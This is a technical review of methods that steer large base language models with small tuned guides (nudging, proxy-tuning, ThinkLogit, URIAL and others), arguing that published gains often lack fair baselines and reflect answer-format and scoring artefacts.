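If the combined system doesn't beat the guide, the large model added nothing on that task but still used memory and compute. This overhead is easy to overlook because papers usually report it relative to the large model. For example, ThinkLogit, the reasoning method from Zhang and colleagues, slows a 32B model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, but it also needs 35 billion parameters in memory, compared with 1.5 billion for the guide alone.

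### Nudging in three model families

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on Llama-2 (a 70B base model with a 7B guide), Gemma-2 (27B with 2B) and OLMo (7B with 1B). They used up to 1,000 questions from each of 11 standard benchmarks: three sets of maths word problems, five of commonsense reasoning, two of symbolic puzzles, and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The prompts contained no worked examples, and all models used greedy decoding. The researchers took the last number in each maths response as its answer and used GPT-4o to compare the other responses with the correct answers.

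The combined system also had one advantage that the guide lacked, because the researchers picked its uncertainty threshold for each family "for the best results": 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two. These are the averages over the 11 benchmarks, with the gains worked out from them:

| Family | Large base | Guide | Combined | Gain over base | Gain over guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 24.1 | 15.4 |
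| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 14.6 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

Nudging improves Gemma-2 by 57.9 points over the base model and by 14.6 over the guide. About three quarters of the larger figure is the gap between the raw 27B model and the tuned 2B one. Nudging seems to help Gemma-2 almost five times as much as OLMo when gains are measured from the base, but only about one and a half times as much when they are measured from the guide. Llama-2's gain over the guide is slightly larger than either Gemma-2's or OLMo's.

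The gains over the guide are still substantial. Across the 33 pairings of family and benchmark, the combined system beats the guide in 28, ties in two and loses in three by at most two points. Against a stricter baseline, whichever of the two models scores higher on each benchmark, the average gains are 10.8 points for Llama-2, 14.4 for Gemma-2 and 6.0 for OLMo.

Fei and colleagues also tested nudging on open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o rating the responses for qualities such as helpfulness and depth. Nudging did about as well as the tuned models. This is a good result for a base model, but it doesn't show a gain over the guide, which is itself a tuned model.

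### Last-letter concatenation

One benchmark, last-letter concatenation, accounts for about half of the Gemma-2 gain. The task is to join the last letters of each word in a name, so "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". The large base model scores 6.7, the guide 4.7 and the combined system 86.0. Without this benchmark, nudging's average lead over the Gemma-2 guide drops from 14.6 points to 7.9.

This task is the study's best evidence for complementary skills, because neither model can do it alone but together they nearly master it. The natural explanation is that the 27B model picks out letters reliably but doesn't answer in a usable way, while the guide starts a step-by-step answer and ends it properly but makes mistakes with the letters.

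Other scores support the first half of that explanation. The directly tuned 27B model scores 82.0, and the raw model scores 62.0 with a fixed prompt and no guide. So the large model already had most of the skill and needed something to draw it out. With OLMo, the base model, the guide, the combination and even the directly tuned model all score 0.0, so the guide had no skill to draw out.

The guide's low score is harder to interpret because this benchmark is very sensitive to format. Fei and colleagues found that Llama-3's tuned models always wrote the extracted letters in capitals, so the tuned 70B model scored 2.7%. It scored 94% once the scoring ignored case. Gemma's 2B guide may have a similar problem or may really be bad at the task. Rescoring its answers with case ignored would be easy and would show how much of the 81-point lead over the guide comes from skill.

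Better evidence of complementary skills would be questions that the combined system gets right and both models get wrong for reasons other than format. Zhang and colleagues give an example from ThinkLogit, a problem about a polynomial whose correct answer is 15. The guide answers 100, the large model 55, and the combined system 15. Counting such questions across a benchmark could show how often this happens, which one chosen example can't.

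Combinations can also do worse than either part. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The raw Gemma model made a repetitive attempt full of Y-words, and its guide wrote a compliment with a few of them. The combined system wrote "You are a helpful assistant." With OLMo, the base model was uncertain at every token, so the guide wrote the entire response. The output was identical to the guide's own but required running both models.

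### When the guide is already good

The most instructive losses for nudging come from Llama-3. Fei and colleagues steered the 70B base model with the tuned 8B model and found that the combination did worse than the guide on many benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Large base | Guide | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 |
| MultiArith (maths) | 57.8 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
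| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Date Understanding | 38.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 |

Adding a 70B base model to the 8B guide lowered the guide's GSM8K score by 4.8 points, but a paper that compared the combination only with the base model could have reported a gain of 28.8 points. The large gain on last-letter concatenation is also doubtful, because the 8B model is one of the models that write the letters in capitals.

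Fei and colleagues attribute the losses to how Meta trained the guide. Llama-3's later training stages directly trained skills such as maths and coding, as well as instruction following. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tuned 8B model scores 51.9 without examples, while the 70B base model scores 41.4 even with them. Nudging is based on the assumption that the large model has more knowledge and the guide is better only in its behaviour. Here the guide was better in both respects, at least in maths, so having the base model write most of the text made the results worse.

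This explanation is plausible, and it's a problem for the method because many newer small models get this kind of training. In the same paper, larger guides barely improved the combined system when the Gemma-2 base model was held fixed. But larger guides are usually much better on their own. On GSM8K, the tuned 2B model scores 63.8 and the tuned 27B model scores 85.4, while nudging with the 2B guide reaches 74.6. If the combined score barely rises as the guide improves, a good enough guide will score higher alone.

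### Proxy-tuning on code

Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they applied proxy-tuning to programming. Their guide was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2 7B further on general code and then on Python. They tested on CodexEval, where the model writes a Python function that fits a description, and DS-1000, which consists of Python problems from StackOverflow. The score is pass@10, an estimate of how often at least one of ten sampled programs passes the tests.

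| Test and large base | Large base | Guide | Combined | Gain over base | Gain over guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval, 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 32.0 | −3.2 |
| CodexEval, 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| DS-1000, 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 16.6 | −10.8 |
| DS-1000, 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 6.7 | −3.0 |

The guide outperforms the combination in three of the four comparisons. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues highlight the 13B results as an improvement of 17 to 32 points over the base model, but at that size the guide outperforms the combination on both tests. They acknowledge the losses in the section on code.

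They read the formula as the guide plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. They suggest that this difference, which reflects extra general pretraining, doesn't help a guide that has already specialised in one field.

Size does matter for code. Meta's directly tuned 70B code model scores 89.2 on CodexEval, about 20 points above the 7B one, so a large model clearly learns more from the code training than a small one does. But trying to add the benefit of size afterwards, using two models that never had that training, doesn't work.

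Facts seem to transfer better. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B guide for each of two tasks, and compared it with the combination:

| Task | Guide | Combined with 13B | Combined with 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 62.7 |
| GSM (maths) | 40.6 | 43.9 | 53.9 |

On trivia, adding the 13B model raises the 7B guide model's score by 0.1 points, while adding the 70B model raises it by 6.9. The 13B version requires running three models, with 27 billion parameters in total, to score almost the same as the guide alone.

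Models combined with the same arithmetic can also outperform both of the component models by a wide margin. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert models that predict tokens into models that predict single bytes. Since all text is made of the same 256 bytes, the same sum can then combine models with different vocabularies. They used this to steer Llama-3.1-8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B.

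On GSM8K the base model scored 55.3, the guide 51.9 and the combination 76.6. On MMLU the scores were 27.8, 35.2 and 59.5. The combination beat the better of the two models by 21.3 points on GSM8K and 24.3 on MMLU, far outside the paper's 95% intervals of about three points or less. The GSM8K result is especially convincing because the prompt included five worked examples, so the base model's errors weren't due to lacking a format to follow. On MMLU the base model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

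Whether the combined system beats the guide alone depends on the task. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, both score 33.5, while the large base model scores 0.88. The combined system gains more than 32 points over the base model, but the base model contributed none of that gain.

### BlendIn and the question of qualification

Results vary this much between model pairs in other families too. Gan and colleagues, who developed BlendIn, first ran ordinary nudging with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. Some pairs did much better than the base model alone, and others did worse. Qwen guides failed on every benchmark when they steered Qwen base models, but had some success steering Llama and Gemma base models. Llama and Gemma guides worked about equally well inside and outside their own families.

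Model pairs in which the guide supplied more of the text tended to score worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest. As a rough rule, results were poor when the guide supplied more than 20% of the tokens. How well the two models' vocabularies matched did not predict success, but with only nine pairs, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 to reach significance.

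Gan and colleagues call this the intervention paradox and attribute it to a chain of errors. The places where the base model is uncertain are often hard for the guide too. A bad word from the guide makes the text stranger, which makes the base model uncertain again and triggers another intervention. The correlation alone can't establish this explanation, since difficult questions could cause both frequent interventions and poor scores.

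They therefore tried ignoring the guide after it had supplied 15% of the tokens. On GSM8K, this lowered the score for all four pairs they tested, for example from 0.54 to 0.46 with a Qwen guide and a Gemma base. So frequent intervention seems to result from a poor match rather than cause the poor score. It is also a reason to test the guide alone, because the more of the text the guide writes, the less clear it is what the large model contributes.

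Gan and colleagues did run the guides alone, but for a different purpose. They included the scores "to prove qualification for guidance", meaning that the guide should be good enough to have something to offer. That is a reasonable check, because a guide that is worse than the base model in every respect has little to transfer. But a guide that passes is also a competitor, and the paper measures BlendIn's gains against nudging instead. Comparing with the guide on TruthfulQA gives a less flattering result:

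| Guide and large base | Guide alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guide, Llama base | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen guide, Gemma base | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gemma guide, Llama base | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama guide, Gemma base | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Nudging never beats the guide here, and BlendIn beats it in two of the four pairs. With 100 questions per test, most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the scores provide little evidence that the base models helped, although they have 8 or 9 billion parameters and the guides have 1 to 1.7 billion.

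### Guides trained to reason

Since 2025, several groups have used logit arithmetic to transfer long, step-by-step reasoning from a small model to a large one. They hope that the guide supplies the habits of checking and revising, and that the large model makes better use of them. *ProxyThinker* (2025) illustrates this with models that answer questions about images. Given a flawed chain of reasoning, the small trained model reflected on it, but in a "shallow" way that mostly restated the answer options. With the logit difference added, the large model reflected and found the right answer.

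Averages over whole benchmarks suggest a modest benefit. Averaging the scores that Ouyang and colleagues report for RAST on six maths benchmarks, with Qwen-2.5 models, gives these results:

| Large base and guide | Large base | Guide | Combined | Gain over base | Gain over guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 7B guide | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 32B, 7B guide | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
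| 32B, 14B guide | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 10.9 | 2.7 |

The combination beats the guide on every benchmark in all three pairings, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small for the extra memory required. With the 7B guide, the 32B system holds 46 billion parameters in memory, counting the small untuned model, and scores 2.8 points more than the 7B guide alone.

Ouyang and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-70B with an 8B guide, which raised its GSM8K score from 56.1 to 82.2. They applied RAST to code as well, where the average score rose from 62.1 to 66.5. Their tables for these experiments don't include the guide's score on its own, so readers can't tell whether the 26-point gain on GSM8K comes from combining the models or whether the 8B guide would have scored about as high alone.

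ThinkLogit makes a stronger case for the large model, at least outside the hardest maths:

| Benchmark | Large model (32B) | Guide (1.5B) | Combined | Gain over guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 11.0 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 7.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 12.9 |
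| LiveCodeBench (code) | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 17.9 |

The lead over the guide is largest in science and code, where the large model was already clearly better, and almost disappears on AIME 2025, where the guide was more than twice as good as the large model. The token limit may have held the guide back. Every model had to finish within 8,192 tokens, half of what Ouyang and colleagues allowed, which probably hurts a model trained to reason at length more than one that writes short solutions.

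Zhang and colleagues also tried guides trained with reinforcement learning, including DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was made by training the original ThinkLogit guide further. That training raised the small model's own score on AIME 2024 from 16.2 to 30.0. Adding the difference between the small model's logits before and after that training to the logits of a 32B model that could already reason raised the large model's score from 45.8 to 47.5. The large model therefore gained 1.7 points, or four more correct answers in 240 attempts, compared with the small model's 13.8 points. The large model alone is by far the stronger baseline here, and the combination barely beats it.

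Two other results from the paper lack the comparison they need. A 7B guide raised the 32B model's AIME 2024 score by 21.2 points, to 35.8. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that ThinkLogit benefits from a more capable guide, but the table doesn't include a score for the 7B guide alone. They also trained the 1.5B guide on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers to correct the large model's mistakes. The main results compare this version with the original guide. The right baseline is the retrained guide alone, since the extra training may have improved the guide's own performance.

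### Other small models within reach

Comparing the combination only with its chosen guide can still be too easy a test, because a user may have access to a better small model. Fei and colleagues steered Gemma-2-27B with the 7B Llama-2 chat model to show that nudging works across model families. On GSM8K the combination scored 65.3, well above the guide alone (25.5) and the 70B Llama-2 chat model (48.5). But the tuned 2B Gemma model scores 63.8 by itself with a small fraction of the compute, and anyone who can download the 27B model can download it too. On MMLU the combination has a clearer lead over the 2B model, 67.0 to 57.5.

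The reasoning experiments contain similar cases. DeepScaleR-1.5B alone scores 30.0 on AIME 2024 and 23.8 on AIME 2025, higher on both than the main ThinkLogit system, which steers a 32B model with a weaker 1.5B model. In the RAST experiments, the 14B model trained with reinforcement learning averages 53.5 alone, close to the 53.7 average of the 32B base model with a 7B guide.

Better small models aren't always available. A company may have trained its guide on private data, or a new base model may come out before anyone has tuned the smaller models in its family. In those cases, the chosen guide is the right baseline. But when a better small model can be downloaded for free, it should also be a baseline.

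### Guides that cannot write

Some guides have no score of their own because they can't produce text. Zhu and colleagues use a supervisor with 4 million parameters, taken from an earlier system called MARA. The large model proposes next tokens, starting with the most probable, and the supervisor accepts or rejects each one. It bases the decision on a state that the large model computes, so it can't run without the large model.

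Zhu and colleagues instead compared their system, TUSA, with four other baselines. TUSA is a version of MARA in which the supervisor checks a token only where the supervisor is confident and the token is informative. The baselines were the large model without the supervisor; MARA itself, in which the supervisor checks every token; ConfPO, which trains the large model on preferences; and a version of TUSA that applies the supervisor to randomly chosen tokens at the same overall rate.

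The random version is the closest substitute for the missing baseline, because it tests whether the guide's particular contribution makes a difference. An automatic judge compared its answers with TUSA's, and the score was TUSA's share of wins minus its share of losses. Averaged over five large models, TUSA led by 7.9 points on the SafeRLHF benchmark, 12.2 on BeaverTails and 6.0 on HarmfulQA, so choosing where to intervene helps.

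It's less clear how much the supervisor's verdicts help. Zhu and colleagues found that its choice between accepting and rejecting is close to a coin toss at most tokens. Their random version changes where the supervisor acts, but the supervisor still decides what to accept. Keeping TUSA's positions and replacing the verdicts with coin tosses would show how much the verdicts help.

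## Why raw base models score so low

Large base models often score far below their real ability in zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples. In Fei and colleagues' nudging experiments, Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the GSM8K word problems by itself, while OLMo-7B, a smaller and much weaker model, solved 18.8%. On MMLU, Gemma scored 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When a 2B guide model supplied about 5% of the tokens, the 27B model scored 74.6% on GSM8K and 66.8% on MMLU.

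Ignorance alone can't explain a score below chance, so many of the outputs probably contained no usable answer. The outputs that Fei and colleagues print show several ways this goes wrong:

- Llama-2-70B answered a question about holiday photos, then invented one about people buying popcorn at the cinema and kept writing variations on it.
- Gemma-2-27B had to say which of four people was an entrepreneur. It added Richard Branson as option E and Steve Jobs as option F, and was still adding options after ZZZ.
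- On another problem, Gemma wrote "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on past "Step 80:", with nothing after any of them.
- On a problem about sharing cherries, Gemma first listed eight questions to ask about the problem. It then solved most of it, but the text ends two steps short of the answer.
- Llama-2-70B gave its answer to the photo question, 29, before any reasoning. The steps that followed included the sum 49 + 8 − 38 = 29, which should be 19.

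Using a raw base model lowers scores much less on some benchmarks. Raw Llama-2-70B scored only 10.0% on GSM8K, a maths test, but 78.3% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Its ARC-Challenge score was slightly higher than that of its Chat version. Science questions may need less step-by-step work. The grading also differed, with GPT-4o judging the science answers and a fixed rule used for the maths answers.

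### When the last number is the wrong one

The maths rule takes the last number in the output as the answer, which works if the model stops after answering. One of the printed problems shows how it can fail. Doxa cuts an apple into 8 slices and eats 1. Her sister eats 1 more than Doxa, and her brother eats 1 more than the sister, so together they eat 6. Suppose the base model gets this right:

1. The model writes that 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so they ate 6 slices.
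2. It doesn't produce an end-of-text token, because on a page of word problems another problem usually comes next.
3. It invents a question about a pear and answers it with 4.
4. Generation stops, either there or at the length limit.
5. The grading rule scans the whole output and extracts 4.
6. The rule compares 4 with the correct answer, 6, and marks the model wrong.

If generation had ended at the word "Question:", the last number would have been 6 and the answer would have counted.

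Llama-2-70B's real output did run on like this, but its first answer was wrong, so ending the text earlier would not have made it correct. It wrote "Answer: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 slices of apple" and then began the same question again.

The same is true of the other three word problems for which Fei and colleagues print this model's output at length. Its first answers were 17 instead of 9, 29 instead of 19, and $600 instead of $1,000. The last question was ambiguous, and the model gave the price of the tickets instead of the whole trip. It later reached $1,000 while answering a question it had invented, but the output breaks off at "$400", so the rule would extract 400.

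These examples show that better answer extraction wouldn't fix all of the base model's errors. Because they illustrate where nudging helps, they don't show how often run-on text was the only reason the base model was marked wrong.

### Three things a guide can supply

A guide can raise the score by making the output stop and contain a readable answer, by getting the large model to reason before it answers, or by adding knowledge or skill that the large model lacks. Only the last of these needs a guide that knows something the base model doesn't. Simple controls can separate them:

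| What the guide may supply | Control to run on the large base model alone |
|---|---|
| Stopping and format | Stop strings, cutting at the first answer, a template, or scoring the options by likelihood |
| A habit of reasoning in steps | A fixed opening phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" |
| Knowledge or skill | Both kinds of control together; what remains of the gain is the best evidence of added skill |

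**Stopping and format** are the easiest causes to check, because researchers can often truncate and rescore stored outputs. Nudging has built-in controls on stopping and repetition. The raw base model evidently ran without them, because its outputs printed in the paper run past "Question:" and repeat themselves at length. A fair baseline would give the base model the same controls.

These controls can also lower scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark that stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points. Some base models also do better without a template. The safest approach is to try a few settings on separate validation questions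 and keep the best.

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and takes the highest, so the model doesn't generate any text. A high score shows that the model already prefers the right answers, but a model can score low even if it has the knowledge, because the method leaves no room for reasoning. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by likelihood and 45.7% on generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%.

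**The reasoning habit** is easy to test at the start of a response. On the apple problem, the nudged system's response opened with a statement that it would solve the problem step by step, and then reached 6. The test is to start the base model's response with the same words and let it continue alone. If it also gets 6, the guide's contribution was the opening. But a fixed phrase can't prompt the model to check its work halfway through, so some of the remaining gain may still come from habit.

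**Knowledge or skill** is harder to isolate. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, offers a useful way to start, developed for comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Let $f$ be the share of answers a model finishes within its token limit, and $r$ the share of finished answers that are correct. The score is $f \times r$, and the gain from system 1 to system 2 splits into two parts:

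$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{(f_2 - f_1)\,r_2}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_1\,(r_2 - r_1)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a base model finishes 20% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 10%. With a guide, it finishes 95% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 57%. If we raise reliability $r$ first and then the finishing rate $f$, 45 points of the 47-point gain come from finishing more answers and 2 from higher reliability. If we raise $f$ first, the split is 37.5 and 9.5.

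Yang separates out a further part, called reach, which covers problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one. Of Yang's measures, reach is the closest to new skill. Across 20 released models, it added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and maths sets.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in finishing made up 82% of the combined changes in finishing and reliability. Yang also selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the original models at the 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the original models scored 0.44 at that limit and the trained models scored 0.68. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 0.80.

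Yang's original models had already learned to reason at length, so these percentages don't apply to raw base models. The same method can still be used on them, and it needs only several stored attempts per question from each system.

### How much the scoring can distort a result

Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. In their most extreme case, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. Its score was 100.0% if unreadable answers were ignored and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong. With a standardised prompt, settings and grading, it scored 70.9%.

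A guide that did nothing except bring Gemma-4 to that 70.9% would appear to add about 71 points under one scoring rule and subtract about 29 under the other. A paper on model combination should therefore report how many outputs were unreadable and how it scored them.

Other errors in the audit were nearly as large. One model scored 0.3% when its output had to match the correct answer exactly, and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with that answer. GPT-5.4 also scored 0.3% on one benchmark, because a five-token limit was below the service's minimum and every request failed. The few correct answers were letters that the extractor happened to find in the error messages. With a 16-token limit, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

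The audit's percentages shouldn't be applied to model combination, because it covers standalone models, most of them tuned, on security questions. Berriche and colleagues didn't test whether the errors transfer to other fields. But papers on combination also use length limits, stop rules and extractors, and a combined system usually answers in the guide's tidier style, so scoring mistakes will tend to lower the raw base model's score more.

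Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar problem with reinforcement learning in a 2025 essay. In most of the seven popular papers they examined, the scores reported for the models before training were too low compared with official or standardised results. The simple fixes they list include better answer parsing, the recommended sampling temperature and the right length limit.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. It put the model's starting score at about 49%, whereas Chandak and colleagues put it at 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be about 6 points for random rewards and 14 for correct ones.

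Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, another of the seven papers, that the same model scored 51.0% before training and 79.2% after training on a single problem. With a baseline of 64.3%, the gain would shrink from 28.2 points to 14.9.

This correction may be too harsh, because better evaluation could have raised the trained models' scores too. A fair comparison would run the base and trained models through the same pipeline, but Chandak and colleagues knew of no public copies of the trained models. The corrected figures are good reason to doubt that the gains were as large as reported, but they are weaker evidence of the true gains.

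Wang and colleagues tested the format explanation on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained it with a reward for any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. Rewarding correct answers on the same training set raised the score to 73.6%, so rewarding readable answers alone produced about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones.

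Misplaced answers explain little of the low score, though. An AI judge that ignored formatting gave the raw model 35.8%, almost the same as the ordinary grader. Wang and colleagues report that up to about 40% of the raw outputs ended in repetition, so many of them may never have reached an answer for a more forgiving extractor to find.

The same problem occurs elsewhere in machine learning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of them under-reported how well the standard methods performed.

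### Newer base models

Some newer base models do much better without help. Llama-3-70B scored 39.7% on GSM8K in Fei and colleagues' test, compared with 10.0% for Llama-2-70B. In the RAST experiments, the raw 32B Qwen2.5 model scored 93.1%, leaving little room for a guide to improve it. A likely reason is that developers now include more questions, worked solutions and instruction-like text in pretraining, though other improvements could also have contributed.

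Gemma-2 came out after Llama-3 and still scored 6.7%, so a later release date does not guarantee a higher score. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.2% on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 57.2% after it.

Newer models can also give a clear answer that the grader misses. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, which ended a response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on maths, the model put the letter B in a typeset box instead. A grader that looked only for boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right.

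Lyu measured this effect on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and its trained version. With answer extractors from public code, the average gain from training was 22.5 points. With an extractor that could read answers in either form, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%. Lyu scored the same outputs twice and treated both models in each pair alike, which avoids the main weakness in Chandak and colleagues' comparison.

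Lyu chose the extractors, so the 82% doesn't correct anyone's published result. The figure also doesn't hold in every case. For a 32B pair trained differently, almost none of the gain came from format, because the base model boxed its answers when prompted to. On ordinary maths problems, both versions of the smaller models boxed nearly all of their readable answers.

High scores from newer base models need checking too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 could reproduce MATH-500 questions word for word from a partial prompt. If a model's pretraining data included the test, the model's high score partly reflects memorisation, and a guide may get credit for drawing out memorised answers.

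### When usable output is a real benefit

A defender of model combination could reply that people need usable answers, and that a model that produces the right answer but buries it under invented questions isn't much help. This is a good argument for open-ended conversation, where no fixed phrase marks the end of a good response and the user has to read all of the output. It also applies under a strict token limit, where Yang notes that finishing on time has practical value even if the original model would reach the answer with more tokens.

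The argument is weaker if a stop string or a better extractor would have the same effect with almost no extra work. It is weaker still if the guide already writes usable answers that are just as accurate, since the user could run the guide alone.

It also doesn't justify presenting a format gain as better reasoning or knowledge. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was meant to test compliance with an output format. Researchers can credit both kinds of gain by reporting the share of usable answers separately from accuracy, with the same stopping and extraction rules for every system.

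## Prompting the large base model instead

Stop strings and fixed opening phrases each test one thing that a guide might supply. A longer prompt can supply several at once by showing the large base model where an answer begins, what it looks like and where it ends. Prompting needs no second model and no access to logits, so anyone who can run a combined system can also run the base model with a good prompt.

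### A ladder of prompts

Prompts for base models range from a pair of labels to several pages of examples. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried four kinds on Llama-2-7B:

- A zero-shot template puts the question under one heading and leaves a second heading for the answer. The headings help the model to start and stop in the right places.
- Plain in-context learning adds a few instructions with ordinary answers before the question.
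- Retrieval chooses new examples for every question. It takes the most similar ones from an index of 800,000 instructions with responses.
- URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", uses one fixed prompt for everything. It consists of written instructions and three examples, with answers that the researchers rewrote in the style of an AI assistant.

OpenAI models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and separately for safety. Averaging the first five ratings gives this ladder:

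| Llama-2-7B with | Quality (five ratings) | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot template | 3.16 | 1.57 |
| Plain examples | 3.42 | 1.97 |
| Retrieved examples | 4.03 | 2.17 |
| URIAL | 4.34 | 4.29 |
| Direct tuning (the Chat model) | 4.36 | 5.00 |

Lin and colleagues average all six ratings, giving retrieval 3.72 and URIAL 4.33. More than half of the difference comes from safety, where URIAL has the advantage of an example that declines a harmful request. For ordinary answers, moving from a bare template to retrieved examples improves quality nearly three times as much as moving from retrieved examples to URIAL.

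A benchmark with one kind of question also allows a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several solved questions from the same task. For example, five solved word problems before a new one show the model that it should reason in steps and where it should put the answer. Such examples help much less in open conversation, where the next request could be for a poem.

### The token-shift finding

URIAL grew out of an experiment on what tuning changes. Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B Chat answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7B the same question and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the Chat model's next token.

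The base model ranked the Chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens at the remaining 7.8% mostly reflected style and caution, such as "Thank" at the start of an answer, "However", "Here", "Remember", list numbers, and the beginnings of an apology. Most words that carried facts were ones the base model would have produced anyway. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results. Averaged over the 1,000 answers, disagreement was highest near the start and declined as the answer went on.

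Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the knowledge and needs the right opening to use it. But the percentages don't show what the base model would write by itself, because at each position it continues text that the tuned model wrote. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and a single different token near the start can lead to a different answer. The finding still suggests that a small amount of steering could be enough.

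Nudging starts from the same finding. Fei and colleagues used the same cut-off, counting a position as related to tuning if the tuned model's token fell outside the base model's top three. The two methods are therefore direct competitors in supplying the missing words. Nudging has a guide write them, while URIAL puts examples of them in the prompt and relies on the base model to imitate them.

### Inside the URIAL prompt

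The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. It opens with instructions that Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama-2 Chat. These introduce a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, call for helpful, honest and well-structured answers, and allow the assistant to decline some controversial requests.

The three examples come next. In the first, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, in the second, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and in the third, what the common types of renewable energy are. The first answer is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests going to the authorities. The other two open with a greeting, give a numbered list with a short heading for each item, and close with a summary and an offer of more help. The user's real question goes at the end, in the same layout.

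With this prompt, Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 over the six ratings, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned version. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 and its Chat version 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, below its Chat version's 4.47.

Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers and also leaned towards the prompted base models. They preferred prompted Mistral in 20.0% of pairs and tuned Mistral in 8.9%. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. They saw no difference in more than 70% of pairs. Even so, matching a 70B model's official tuning with a page and a half of text was striking in 2023. Lin and colleagues found the prompted models weak at maths and coding, and wrote that such tasks may still need tuning.

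### What later tests found

The result has not held up well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with official tuned models on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. These are some of their pairs:

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned |
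|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
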